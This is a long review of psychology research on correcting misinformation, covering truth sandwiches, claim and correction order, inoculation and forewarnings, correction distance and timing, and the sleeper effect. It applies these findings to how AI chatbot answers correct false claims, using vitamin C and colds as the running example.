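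This test is weaker evidence about order than the other two, because the articles differed in several ways. The conventional ones repeated the false claim in the headline and introduction, and half of them carried an explicit label. Tulin and colleagues had warned that a truth sandwich might make the verdict less clear, which could explain why it failed. However, its readers rated the fact-checkers' intentions about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale than readers of three of the conventional articles did.

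Some studies that seem to support the truth sandwich don't test whether order matters. *Debunking Meat Myths Using the Truth Sandwich*, for example, tested 537 German meat consumers immediately and after two weeks. It compared truth sandwiches about different myths with a control text, but not with a correction in another order. Such a study can show that a truth sandwich works, but not whether it works better than a correction that starts with the myth.

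### A false report and its retraction

In the experiments above, the correction usually came within a few sentences of the claim. News readers often see a false report and its correction further apart, and in either order. Someone may read a fact-check on social media and only later come across the story it refutes.

Dai, Yu and Shen (2021), in *The Effects of Message Order and Debiasing Information in Misinformation Correction*, studied this with a fictional report about a van accident. The report gave two causes, a driver who did not signal properly and a standing passenger who distracted the driver, and identified one as a mistake. Some participants read the mistaken cause in the fourth paragraph and the true one in the fourteenth, and others read them in the reverse order. The researchers also varied which cause was true, so that the result could not be due to one cause being more memorable.

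The 271 participants then answered three questions about what had really happened, for a maximum score of 3. Across two tests a week apart, those who read the correction last averaged 2.29 and those who read it first averaged 1.77. The effect size (d) was about 0.6, far larger than for any difference between formats in the truth sandwich experiments. Participants forgot some details over the week, but the advantage of reading the correction last did not shrink.

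There are two reasons not to apply this result directly to AI answers. First, ten paragraphs separated the two causes, and that distance may have harmed one order more than the other. Second, readers expect later findings to replace earlier ones, so a false cause near the end of a news report can look like the latest update, while an answer about vitamin C has no such timeline. The researchers asked participants whether they had first read the inaccurate cause, "from an earlier investigation", or the true cause from a more recent one. Of the people who had read the true cause first, 48, or roughly a third, remembered the opposite order.

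Dai and colleagues also found that people remembered the truth better when the report explained how the mistake had arisen (2.21 compared with 1.84). Connor Desai and Reimers found no reliable benefit from such explanations in the warehouse story. Knowing why investigators made the mistake may help people remember which account was right without telling them what caused the fire.

A newer experiment also supports putting the correction second, but the benefit did not last. In *The information processing of fake news*, Olenberger, Schoch and Utz (2026) showed 287 people a simulated Facebook feed that mixed real news stories with invented ones. The correction was a warning label and three headlines containing verified information. One group saw it over the blurred false story and had to acknowledge it before reading on. A second group saw it below the story, and a control group saw no corrections.

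Participants found the false stories least believable when the correction came below. The researchers then tested what people had taken in by simulating a conversation. For example, someone asks how the presentation of a new hydrogen train went, and the participant chooses a reply based on the false story, the verified information or neither. People who saw the correction below the story were less likely to pass on the false version, but this advantage faded over two weeks. The correction was always in the same post as the story, so the experiment compared corrections before the story with corrections just below it, not with corrections that arrive later.

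Results from other studies are mixed. Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe an experiment by Vraga and colleagues in which Instagram posts paired a climate myth with a humorous factual correction. People held fewer misperceptions when the correction came after the myth. *Scrolling Through Fake News* found no effect of the order of a false report and its retraction. *How to Become Right When You are Wrong* reports two experiments, with 67 and 51 people, that presented a true and a false cause in opposite orders. The false cause had some influence in both. In a third experiment, with 54 people, it had less influence when the text directly related the two causes to each other. These samples are too small to settle the matter, but the third result suggests that connecting a false claim to its correction may matter more than their order.

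### Why the results differ

How each text ended can explain much of the disagreement. In the two clean tests of the truth sandwich, both versions ended with accurate information, and they worked equally well. In the experiment where the myth-first format worked better after a delay, the fact-first version ended by restating the myth. Kotz and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which a truth sandwich and a myth-first text worked about equally well, and a text that ended with the myth did worse. *One Dose Is Not Enough* reports that the benefit of corrective information about COVID-19 also shrank when misinformation followed it in a separate message.

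Swire-Thompson and colleagues found no reliable difference between myth-first and fact-first texts on an immediate test, and a small advantage for myth-first texts after one to three weeks. This pattern fits co-activation somewhat better than recency, the idea that people remember best what they read last, because a recency effect should be strongest right after reading and then fade. Under co-activation, a reader who already has the claim in mind can see which belief each fact contradicts, while a reader who gets the explanation first has to make that connection afterwards. The evidence against recency is not strong, because the immediate and delayed tests used different people and the immediate test had only 99. The researchers could not tell the two explanations apart.

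The effect of order also depends on what researchers measure. Dai and colleagues found a large effect on whether people remembered which of two causes was the true one, a task that depends heavily on keeping the two accounts apart. Belief in a familiar claim about alcohol or vaccines also depends on what people already knew and how convincing they find the explanation. Those are the same in every version of the text, so order has less influence on belief.

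Some of the differences may be due to chance. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found two differences between the orders, one favoring fact-first on a single question and the other favoring myth-first by a small margin. Neither pattern appeared among the 1,002 students in the online course. Experiments large enough to detect small effects, such as the one in Germany, have found no effect of order when both versions explain the error and end on the truth.

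For a short answer that explains why a claim is false, the order therefore probably matters little, and the main thing to avoid is putting the false claim last. The warning-first answer about vitamin C nearly does this, because it names the two popular ideas only after the trial results. In the version with the correction straight after the claims, readers know which ideas are wrong when they reach the evidence. A writer who prefers to open with the trial results could restate them at the end, as the *Debunking Handbook* recommends. The experiments suggest that this repetition is harmless, but not that it works better than a plain myth-first correction.

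Order may matter even less when the user has stated the claim in the question. Someone who asks "Does vitamin C prevent colds?" already has the claim in mind, so an answer that begins with "no" and the trial results is in effect a myth-first correction. Order matters more when the chatbot brings up a false belief the user had not mentioned.

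## When does a warning given in advance protect the reader?

The "false" tags that did poorly when placed before headlines gave no reasons, though a warning can include them. In experiments, a warning protects best when it refutes the particular argument the reader is about to see. But the same refutation seems to work at least as well after the claim.

Three kinds of warning could open the answer about vitamin C. A claim-specific warning names one false claim and refutes it:

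> You may have heard that a daily dose of vitamin C prevents colds. In trials, ordinary people who took it caught about as many colds as people on a placebo.

A technique warning describes a way of misleading people that could support many false claims:

> Supplement sellers often quote customers who took a tablet and soon felt better. Most colds clear up within days anyway, so such stories are poor evidence.

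A bare notice gives no details:

> Some popular ideas about vitamin C are false.

### Refuting an attack before it arrives

Claim-specific warnings have the longest research history. In 1961, William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested whether a weak attack on a belief could protect it from a stronger one. They called this inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. They used cultural truisms, their term for beliefs so widely shared that people rarely hear them challenged. Some participants received a refutational defense, which presented a few arguments against the belief and refuted them. Others received a supportive defense, which gave only arguments in favor, or no defense at all. A few days later, they all read a strong attack on the belief.

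The refutational defense protected the belief better than the supportive one. McGuire argued that people see little point in studying reasons for a belief they find obvious. A weak attack shows them that someone could challenge it, which motivates them to defend it, and the refutation gives them arguments to use.

The 1961 paper reported too few statistics to calculate an exact effect size. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands. The students read essays about the benefits of antibiotics and the importance of investing in education, then read the attacks two to seven days later. They rated their beliefs from 1 to 15.

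| Essay before the attack | Belief after the essay | Belief after the attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections, each refuted | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| No essay | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

The smaller drop in the first row corresponds to a d of about 0.5 compared with the supportive essay and 0.4 compared with no essay. These figures make the protection look larger than it was, because the inoculated students started from a lower level. After the attack, their beliefs were only about 0.6 points stronger than those of the other groups, a d of roughly 0.3. The researchers also excluded 188 students who rated either belief below 10, but only after the students had read the essays, so the remaining groups may not have been fully comparable.

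A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found effects of a similar size. Inoculation worked better than no treatment (d of about 0.4) and better than a supportive message (d of about 0.2), although only about half of the studies included a supportive message.

A companion experiment shows what this protection depends on. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) tested 168 students on health truisms, such as the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year. Some attacks used the arguments refuted in the defense, and others used new ones. The defense came either before or after the attack. Students who read neither averaged 12.44 on a 15-point scale, and those who read only an attack averaged 9.94. The table shows the averages for students who read both.

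| Defense | Same arguments, defense first | Same arguments, attack first | New arguments, defense first | New arguments, attack first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation only | 12.16 | 12.31 | 9.96 | 9.62 |
| Supporting arguments only | – | – | 10.54 | 10.42 |
| Both | 11.51 | 12.19 | 11.25 | 11.66 |

Refutation alone gave students almost complete protection against the arguments it covered and none against new ones. Adding supporting arguments protected them against new arguments too. Whether the defense came before or after the attack made no reliable difference. McGuire had expected defenses to work better after the attack, and the averages for the combined defense were in that direction, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

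In two earlier experiments, refutation alone did protect people against new arguments. In those experiments the attack came two days or a week after the defense, whereas here everything happened in one session. McGuire suggested that people need time to think of their own reasons for a belief they have never had to defend.

Someone reading an AI answer has only seconds to prepare between the warning and the claim, so an opening refutation should address the argument that the answer goes on to mention. If the answer later mentions Linus Pauling's support for vitamin C, an opening that deals only with customers' stories leaves the reader unprepared for an appeal to a Nobel laureate's authority. Adding the trial results to the opening should prepare the reader better.

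Inoculation also requires that the reader already hold the belief it is meant to protect. A reader who thinks that vitamin C prevents colds would read the same opening as a correction. The method can protect false beliefs too. A supplement seller could present a weak version of the trial evidence and refute it, which would prepare customers to dismiss the real trials.

### Warnings that give no reasons

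Many experiments have tested forewarnings, which tell people that someone is about to try to persuade them but do not refute the message. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, combined these experiments in two meta-analyses. Across 17 studies that measured attitudes after the message, warned people were less persuaded than unwarned people (d = 0.38). But in the seven studies that allowed the comparison, warned people still moved toward the message relative to people who received neither the warning nor the message (d = 0.21).

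The effect of a warning depended on whether people cared about the topic. It made little difference whether the warning announced an intent to persuade, the topic and position of the message, or all of these. In six studies that compared topics, warnings had a large effect when the topic affected people directly (d = 0.92) and essentially none when it did not (d = 0.01). For example, students resisted more when a proposed exam requirement would apply to them than when it would start years later. Warnings also had no detectable effect when people had to do an unrelated task before the message. Wood and Quinn conclude that a warning works by prompting people to think of counterarguments, which requires motivation and attention.

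Before the message arrived, warnings had the opposite effect, moving people toward the position they expected to hear (d = 0.37), especially when they expected it from an expert. Wood and Quinn think that people agreed early to avoid looking gullible when the message later persuaded them. The shift largely disappeared if the experimenter canceled the message. This early shift should matter little in an AI answer, where the claim comes straight after the warning.

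A bare notice that some statements are false contains even less information than most forewarnings, since it may not identify which position to resist. It can still weaken the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes statements seem truer. Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz found in 2020 that repetition had less influence on people who were told beforehand that some of the statements they would read were false. In a 2017 study, Nadarevic and Aßfalg also reduced the effect by describing it to people and asking them to avoid it. Neither warning eliminated the effect.

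This benefit is probably small for a single answer, which usually states a false claim only once or twice. A bare notice at the top might help someone who is deciding whether to take a supplement and motivated to check each statement, but it will probably do little for someone skimming out of mild curiosity. The standing disclaimers in AI interfaces are also bare notices, and people see them so often that they may stop reading them.

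### How long protection lasts

A warning about a misleading technique can cover many claims, including ones its writer did not foresee. *Testing Mechanisms and Effects of Inoculation* (2022) points out that identifying the faulty reasoning in an upcoming argument can protect people even without an explicit forewarning. Many recent prebunking campaigns use this approach.

Fransen and colleagues see a weakness in warnings about manipulation techniques. Classic inoculation strengthens a belief about a particular topic, while these warnings teach people to recognize manipulation. Recognizing that a message is manipulative may not stop it from influencing what a person believes. Many tests of these warnings measure only whether people find misleading posts unreliable, so they can't rule out this problem.

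*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly protection fades in five experiments with 11,759 people. One experiment used a claim-specific text about the scientific consensus on climate change. Participants later read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, and estimated the share of climate scientists who accept that humans are causing global warming. Without the text, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. When participants read the text just before the petition, the estimate rose from 85% to 92%. This rise above the starting level means that the text informed people as well as protecting them from the petition.

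The benefit of the text was large at first (d = 0.74) but fell by about half after eight days (0.38) and further after 29 days (0.28). Some participants read the text a second time after eight days, which Maertens and colleagues call a booster. Their benefit at 29 days was 0.48, higher than for people who read it once, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085).

The booster improved memory of the text (d = 0.74) but did not increase people's motivation to resist misinformation. Memory was also a better predictor than motivation of how long protection lasted. These results conflict with the part of inoculation theory that attributes lasting resistance mainly to a sense of threat, and they fit the view that people return to believing a false claim because they forget the counterevidence.

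In another experiment, 674 people played either a game that teaches six misleading techniques or an unrelated one. Immediately afterwards, players of the first game rated misleading posts as much less reliable than the control group did (d = 0.78). After nine days the effect had shrunk to 0.24 and was no longer statistically significant, and a booster game did not reliably restore it. By contrast, in three experiments with a short video about emotional manipulation, the effects could last a month. The format may therefore matter as much as whether the warning covers a claim or a technique.

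In the climate experiment, the delay came between the warning and the misleading claim, as it would for someone who reads an AI answer today and sees an advertisement for vitamin C three weeks later. A claim-specific warning should still help that reader, but perhaps only half as much or less, and a chatbot could renew the effect by repeating the refutation when the topic comes up again. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the warning and the claim appear together and the delay comes afterwards, which is the usual case for a claim within an answer. The main evidence there is the week-long experiment with headline tags, where early tags did worst.

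### The same refutation before or after the claim

A fair test of timing uses the same text in both positions. Tay, Hurlstone and colleagues (2022) did this in *A comparison of prebunking and debunking interventions for implied versus explicit misinformation*, with 735 Americans and an article attacking fair trade. One version of the article stated that intermediaries take up to 95% of the extra money consumers pay. The other only hinted at this through anecdotes and leading questions. Some participants read a detailed refutation before the article, some read the same refutation after it, and some read no refutation.

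Participants then answered five inference questions by dividing points among possible answers. Reading the refutation before the misinformation reduced reliance on the misinformation (d = 0.73) compared with no refutation, as did reading it afterwards (d = 0.89). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.108). Participants also wrote a social media post about fair trade. Those who read the refutation afterwards wrote posts that were slightly more favorable to fair trade (d = 0.24) and slightly less likely to promote the misinformation than those who read it first. Neither position reliably changed how much people would pay for fair-trade products.

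Prebunking did not work better against hints, although the researchers had expected it to because readers may find it hard to match a later correction to a claim that the article only implied. The refutation was detailed and named the claim explicitly, which may have solved that problem whether it came before or after the article.

A larger experiment also slightly favored debunking. In *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, Bruns, Dessart and colleagues (2024) showed 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland a misleading news article about climate change or COVID-19 vaccines. Prebunks and debunks both roughly halved the odds that a person would strongly agree with the article's main claim. The odds of agreement were 17% lower after a debunk than after a prebunk, a difference of one to four percentage points in each answer category. Debunks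 also discouraged more people from sharing the article approvingly, by about three percentage points. Both made the article seem less credible, to the same degree.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the prebunks warned about common misleading strategies while the debunks refuted the article itself. It does suggest that correcting a claim afterward works slightly better than opening with a warning about misleading techniques.

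Smaller comparisons of prebunking and debunking have had mixed results. Tay and colleagues cite two studies in which prebunking worked better than debunking, one about vaccines and one about attempts to politicize science. They also cite an experiment in which debunking worked whether it gave facts or exposed faulty logic, but prebunking worked only when it exposed the faulty logic. An earlier meta-analysis favored debunking, but it had 56 effect sizes for debunking and only six for prebunking.

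Tay and colleagues and Bruns and colleagues both measured beliefs right after participants finished reading, so the results could be different a few weeks later. For now, there is little reason to move a good refutation from just after a claim to the top of an answer. Prebunking is most useful when nobody can add a correction later, such as when the reader will meet the claim on another site.

### Do warnings make readers distrust true statements?

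A warning may lower belief in true statements as well as false ones. The inoculation experiments offer weak evidence of this. In the study by Fransen and colleagues, inoculated students believed the truisms less, before any attack, than students who had read only supporting arguments. They also scored 0.22 points lower than students who had read nothing, though that difference could be due to chance. McGuire found the same pattern, with an average belief of 11.30 after a refutation alone and 12.44 with no messages, but again the difference was not statistically significant. If the effect is real, an answer that raises an obscure objection to a true claim may slightly weaken belief in that claim, even if it refutes the objection well. Raising the objection is therefore worthwhile mainly if the reader is likely to meet it elsewhere.

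Hoes and colleagues found clearer evidence of harm. Fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false information, but also made accurate information seem less credible.

Research on inoculation is more encouraging. Meta-analyses by Huang and colleagues (2024) and Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that inoculation improves people's ability to tell true news from false. Simchon and colleagues also found no general shift toward judging news unreliable, which matters because this ability can improve on average even if people believe true news slightly less. One plausible explanation for these results is that, unlike a general reminder that misinformation is common, inoculation shows people how a specific kind of deception works, which helps them separate false items from true ones.

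A warning that doesn't identify the error is a poor choice for a mostly accurate answer because it can also make readers doubt the true statements. If an answer contains nine true statements and one false one, and a general notice at the top lowers belief in each by one point on a ten-point scale, the reader's beliefs become more accurate about only one of the ten statements and less accurate about the rest. A warning that identifies the false claim and explains the error gives the reader much less reason to doubt the other nine.

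## How close to the claim must the correction be?

An answer can correct a false claim in the next sentence, several paragraphs later, or in a later turn of the conversation. In experiments, distant corrections have usually worked about as well as closer ones, at least over gaps of up to two days, even though most explanations of the continued influence effect predict that distance weakens a correction. Whether the correction restates the claim seems to matter more.

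### Corrections that restate the claim

A correction that restates the claim brings it back to mind (co-activation), which could make up for the distance between the two. Ullrich Ecker, Joshua Hogan and Stephan Lewandowsky tested this in 2017 with 60 undergraduates, according to *Can Repeating False Information Help People Remember True Information?*, an article on the website Shaping Tomorrow's World. The students read pairs of news stories, and in half of the pairs the second story corrected something in the first. Some corrections gave only the new information, some implied that it replaced an earlier report, and some stated both the old claim and the new one, as in "The earthquake had a magnitude of 6.8, not 7.2 as first reported."

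The students then answered questions that the false claim could influence. The claim influenced their answers most after corrections that gave only the new information, and least after corrections that restated the claim. The experiment didn't test whether the advantage of restating it lasts.

Wahlheim and two other psychologists found a similar benefit in *Reminders of Everyday Misinformation Statements Can Enhance Memory* (2020), which reports two experiments with 96 people each. Participants read true and false statements from news websites, followed by corrections of the false ones. When a reminder of the false statement came just before its correction, people recalled the facts better and had more accurate beliefs. The benefit was larger when they remembered the false statement and remembered that it had been corrected.

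The later experiments by Wahlheim and colleagues extended the test to a month. Participants read and rated 48 headlines before seeing any corrections, so dozens of other headlines usually separated a claim from its correction. One correction format gave only the true detail, such as the state that receives the most federal money. The other two repeated the false detail, one with just a "false" label and the other with the true detail as well. Right after the corrections, people believed false headlines more if they had seen only the true detail than if they had seen either of the other formats (d of at least 0.40). The true detail alone was still the least effective format after a week. After a month, it worked about as well as the "false" label alone, and giving both details worked better than either.

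People were also less likely to recognize later that a headline had been corrected if the correction gave only one of the two details. When they failed to recognize a true-detail correction at both tests, they believed the false headline slightly more than they had at the start. The correction may not have caused this increase, because people may be less likely to remember corrections of headlines they find plausible.

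Kemp and colleagues compared two kinds of reminder in three experiments. A complete reminder repeated the earlier false headline, while a partial one left out the key detail, which people were asked to recall. After either reminder, people saw a headline with the true detail. In the second and third experiments, a quiz of 56 general knowledge questions, lasting at least seven minutes, separated some or all of the false headlines from their corrections. The last column compares memory for the true detail with memory for similar details on topics where people had seen no false headline.

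| Experiment | False headline | Reminder | Corrections remembered | Recall of the true detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (93 students) | Seen twice, no quiz | Complete | 65% | Lower |
| 1 | Seen twice, no quiz | Partial | 54% | Lower still |
| 2 (199 students) | Seen once, before the quiz | Complete | 62% | Lower |
| 2 | Seen once, before the quiz | Partial | 65% | Higher |
| 3 (206 students) | Seen once, after the quiz | Partial | 70% | No reliable difference |
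| 3 | Seen once, before the quiz | Partial | 67% | Higher |

The third experiment tested distance directly. When the quiz added a few minutes between the claim and the correction, students could fill in the missing detail for 59% of the false headlines, compared with 62% without the quiz. But the delay made no reliable difference to how well they later remembered the true detail or the fact that there had been a correction.

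The complete reminders are closer to what a chatbot writes, since an answer rarely asks the reader to fill in a blank. They left people with worse memory for the truth than if they had never seen the false headline. But every correction in these experiments included a reminder, so this result is not a reason to leave reminders out. In the 2020 experiments, corrections without reminders worked less well than corrections with them.

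### Refutations and plain facts

Educational psychologists have studied the same problem using refutation texts, which keep the claim and its correction together by stating a misconception, saying that it is wrong and explaining the correct idea. When a text gives only the facts, readers have to connect those facts with a claim they came across elsewhere.

Washington State University's *Facts alone fall short in correcting science misinformation* describes an experiment in which students read two articles about water fluoridation. One falsely said it is harmful, and the other presented the scientific consensus that it is safe and prevents dental disease. The accurate article either began by refuting the misinformation or gave just the facts, and it came either before or after the false one. Students learned something in all four groups, but those who read the false article and then just the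 facts did worst.

Reading the facts soon after the claim was therefore not enough. The refutation restated the claim, so it depended less on the reader remembering the other article. Similarly, a chatbot writing a section headed "What the evidence says" could list trial results and leave readers to work out which earlier statement they contradict, or it could identify that statement.

An explanation can also help readers replace old information. Suppose a story describes a woman as a vegetarian and later mentions that she now eats meat. Readers who still have the old fact in mind may slow down when she orders a steak. *Can illustrating updated information help prevent the activation of outdated information?* describes experiments in which Kendeou and colleagues eliminated this slowdown by adding a single sentence explaining why such a change had occurred. Normal reading speed doesn't prove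 that the old fact has lost all influence, but the result suggests that a sentence of explanation is worth the space.

### Minutes, days or a week between claim and correction

In *Correcting Misinformation in News Stories*, Rich and Zaragoza (2020) compared corrections that came minutes after a false report with corrections that came two days later. They found no evidence that the delay mattered. In three experiments, belief in the false report rose over the two days after the correction, even though people still remembered it.

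Even the study's early correction came about ten minutes after the claim, much later than a correction in the next sentence of an answer would. The comparison therefore can't show whether the first ten minutes matter, but it suggests that once a reader has moved on, another two days make little difference.

Jia (2024), in *The effect of correction timing on the continued influence effect of misinformation*, cites a 2022 experiment by Miller and colleagues that also found no overall difference between correcting a claim after ten minutes and after two days. Jia then tested longer gaps with 86 Chinese undergraduates. All of them read the part of a short story that contained a false claim and answered questions about it. One group then read the rest, including the correction, immediately, another a day later, and a third a week later. The stories were six sentences long, so the immediate correction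 was much closer to the claim than in the earlier experiments.

Delaying the correction by a day made no reliable difference. Delaying it by a week had mixed results. When the correction gave an alternative explanation, students in the one-week group relied on the false claim in their reasoning more than the other two groups did (p = 0.03 and 0.02), but their belief ratings were worse only for stories with little relevance to their own lives. When the correction came from an authoritative source, the one-week group relied on the claim in their reasoning more than the one-day group but not reliably more than the immediate group, and belief ratings did not differ.

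This is weak evidence that a week is too long. With 25 to 31 students per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.75 or larger. The same students took part in both studies, so if the one-week group happened to be more credulous, that could have affected both results. No group read the claims without a correction, so Jia could not measure how much the corrections helped.

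Closer corrections may help some readers more than others. In *The promise and peril of real-time corrections to political misperceptions*, Garrett and Weeks compared corrections displayed with a false political claim to corrections shown after a short unrelated task. The immediate corrections were modestly more effective overall, but only among people already inclined to reject the claim, not among those inclined to believe it.

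### Separating the claim and correction without adding time

Distance may also matter because readers treat the claim and correction as parts of different events. People tend to divide experience into episodes when their surroundings change, and they find it harder to recall something from a room they have just left. In *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker used this tendency to separate a claim from its correction while keeping the time between them about the same.

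In the first experiment, 112 Australian students read a report in 12 short messages. The first six included a false cause (in one version, that bad weather had forced a plane to land), and the last six included the correction. Half of the students moved to a different room between the two sets. Both groups then answered questions in a third room, and the researchers scored their reliance on the false cause from 0 to 10.

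Students who changed rooms scored 3.57, and those who stayed scored 4.00. People in a separate online sample who read no correction scored 6.50. The researchers had predicted that changing rooms would weaken the correction, but the data were about nine times as likely if changing rooms made no difference as if it weakened the correction.

Sanderson and colleagues deliberately wrote corrections that did not restate the claim, because a restatement might have helped students connect the correction to it. That should have favored their prediction, but the corrections still worked about as well when the room changed.

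The second experiment used virtual reality to make the separation more noticeable. Participants played a detective investigating a burglary, and one clue implicated the homeowner's son. They later read emails retracting several clues, including that one, either at the crime scene or at a police station. Among the first 100 people to finish, those who had changed location relied on the false clue less (3.43 compared with 4.24). The evidence that changing location helped was weak, and the change did not affect whom participants charged.

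One possible reason for the advantage is that the separation stopped the two accounts from interfering with each other. But the groups also differed in what happened after the correction. Everyone ended up in an interrogation room, but those who had stayed at the crime scene passed through the police station on the way, so they changed location twice between the correction and the questions, while the others changed only once. The extra move could have made the correction harder to remember.

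A new heading in an AI answer is a much smaller change than a new room, so the heading alone is unlikely to make a correction less effective. But the experiments can't rule out a small effect.

A writer can also repeat a correction at different distances from the claim. For the master's thesis *Will Spacing Retractions Modulate the Continued Influence Effect?*, Arreola ran two experiments that placed repeated retractions either together in a news story or spread among its messages. Two retractions worked no better than one, but three reduced references to the false claim more than one did. Spreading out the retractions made no difference, whether there were two or three.

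### Why delayed feedback can work better

Research on learning suggests that a correction might work better after a delay. In some experiments, students who give a wrong answer remember the right one better if they see it later rather than straight away. One explanation is that the delay spaces out their study of the material, which usually helps people remember it longer. Another is that the wrong answer has faded from memory by then, so it competes less with the right one.

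The second explanation could apply to an AI answer that states a false claim. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* explains that, in some theories of memory, true and false information compete more when people see them close together. That could make it harder to remember which was true.

So far, though, studies have not clearly shown an advantage to delaying feedback on false claims. Rich and Zaragoza's two-day delay gave readers plenty of time to forget the claim but didn't make the correction more effective. In Jia's experiment, the longest delay did worst on some measures and best on none.

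Several differences could explain this. A student has usually tried to answer the question before getting feedback, and the feedback repeats the question, which brings the student's answer back to mind. A reader of a news story has made no such attempt, and a late correction may not mention the claim. The student also knows the answer has yet to be checked, while the reader may accept the claim and start drawing conclusions from it.

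Delayed feedback is therefore most promising when a chatbot is quizzing someone who wants to remember the material. The chatbot could wait until the end of the quiz, then repeat each question with the right answer. An immediate correction is better when the chatbot itself introduces the false claim, or when the reader might act on it. Someone who reads that a gram of vitamin C a day protects best could order a bottle before seeing the correction.

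### Three distances in an AI answer

Corrections in the next sentence have the most direct support. The experiments on truth sandwiches, for example, put "this is false" straight after the claim, and those corrections worked. They don't show that the same words would have worked less well farther away. In the warehouse-fire experiment that compared an immediate correction with one six messages later, the immediate one worked no better, though the groups were small. The better reason to put the correction in the next sentence is that nearly everyone who reads the claim will also read the correction, and it will be clear which claim it refers to.

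The closest evidence on putting corrections in a separate section at the end comes from the warehouse experiment and the experiments with different rooms. In both, a correction still worked after several intervening messages. But participants read one short story with a single important false claim, and the researchers made sure they saw every message. Applying these results to an AI answer requires extrapolation, because the answer may contain several false claims and readers can skim it or stop early.

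A correction at the end should therefore restate each claim it covers. This one makes the reader look back:

> The evidence does not support the popular ideas described above.

This one does not:

> Trials contradict the idea that a daily dose of vitamin C prevents colds, and the idea that a gram or more protects best.

The second sentence should work better, especially if the answer also contains true statements about vitamin C. The reminder experiments support this advice, but they tested headlines and news stories rather than the last section of a long answer.

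A correction in a later turn could come minutes, days or weeks after the claim. The experiments with delays of ten minutes to a week cover much of that range, and they suggest that a correction two days later can work about as well as one ten minutes later. But they don't account for readers who never see the correction, because the researchers analyzed only participants who returned to read it. A chatbot user may never come back, or may start a new conversation in which the subject does not arise.

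That makes a later turn a poor place for the only correction of a claim that the chatbot can already identify as false, though it may still be a good place to repeat a correction. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, which reports two experiments with 6,983 people, found that simple reminders made the effects of fact-checks last longer. If a user who has already read the trial results later asks which fruits contain the most vitamin C, the chatbot could add that eating more of them is unlikely to prevent colds.

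When a chatbot detects its mistake only in a later turn, it should say what it originally claimed and why that was wrong, since the user may not remember the claim well enough to recognize the new information as a correction.

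## Does a caveat fade faster than the claim it qualifies?

A reader may forget a caveat sooner than the claim it qualifies, even when the two are side by side. The claim can then become more persuasive in the weeks after reading, which is called the sleeper effect. Researchers have produced this effect mainly by putting the caveat after the message, but the effect is usually small and often fails to appear. More commonly, a correction wears off and belief drifts back toward where it started. Conversations with AI have given mixed results, with one effect lasting two months and another disappearing within a week.

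### Two explanations of the sleeper effect

*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) traces the idea to research on American soldiers during the Second World War. Psychologists showed soldiers an army propaganda film and found that it had shifted their opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They suspected that the soldiers still remembered the message but had forgotten its source. A 1951 experiment cast doubt on this explanation, because most people could still name an untrustworthy source when tested later.

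Researchers then proposed dissociation, in which a reader remembers both the message and the reason to distrust it, but the link between them weakens. Weeks later, a question about vitamin C may remind the reader of the arguments for taking it but not of the caveat. The selective retrieval account of continued influence is a similar explanation applied to corrections.

*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) proposed differential decay instead. On this account, the message and the caveat act as two opposing messages, and the influence of each fades at its own rate. The two may never have been strongly linked in memory, so the explanation doesn't require a link to break.

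An invented example shows how this works. An answer argues at length that a gram of vitamin C a day protects best against colds, then ends with a caveat. At first, the arguments push the reader toward the claim with a strength of 1.0, and the caveat pushes back just as hard. The influence of the arguments halves every four weeks and that of the caveat halves every week, so after t weeks:

net influence = 2^(−t/4) − 2^(−t)

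Right after reading, the net influence is 0, and the caveat seems to have worked perfectly. After two weeks, the arguments have a strength of 0.71 and the caveat 0.25, so the net influence is 0.46. The net influence peaks in the third week and falls to 0.34 by week six. The reader is still more convinced than right after reading, because the caveat has weakened faster than the arguments.

If the caveat had started at half the strength, the net influence would have been 0.50 immediately and 0.35 after six weeks. The stronger caveat makes a large difference at first but almost none after six weeks. If the stronger caveat had also halved every four weeks, the net influence would have stayed at 0. In this example, how long a caveat lasts matters more than how strong it is at first.

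The two explanations differ on whether order matters. If the link between message and caveat weakens with time, a sleeper effect should occur whichever comes first. Under differential decay, it should occur mainly when the caveat comes last. Readers who see the caveat first may argue with the message as they read, which weakens the message's influence and links it to the caveat in memory. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) makes the related prediction that early information about a source's credibility shapes the reader's mental model of events, while late information stays separate and has only a temporary link to the message.

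### Seventeen experiments on the position of the cue

Pratkanis and colleagues tested the effect of order in 17 experiments. In the first 16, a total of 478 people read many short messages on a computer. Some messages praised invented brands and named either the manufacturer or the magazine *Consumer Reports* as the source. Others argued for a policy, such as free textbooks in public schools, and came with a note that attacked or supported the source's credibility. Participants saw up to 20 other screens before each opinion question, so these experiments measured changes within a single session.

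When the discounting cue came after the message, agreement rose slightly with delay, by an average of 0.065 across 13 tests. When the cue came before or with the message, the average was −0.016, indistinguishable from zero. These figures are the trend over time divided by its standard deviation, so they are not directly comparable to the usual d.

Only five of the 26 tests behind these averages found a statistically significant sleeper effect, four of them with the cue after the message. Three times, the researchers found a significant effect and then failed to repeat it. With the cue two screens after the message, they first found an effect of 0.31, then 0.04 in a nearly identical experiment. With the cue before the message, they found one significant effect of 0.22, then −0.12 in the next experiment.

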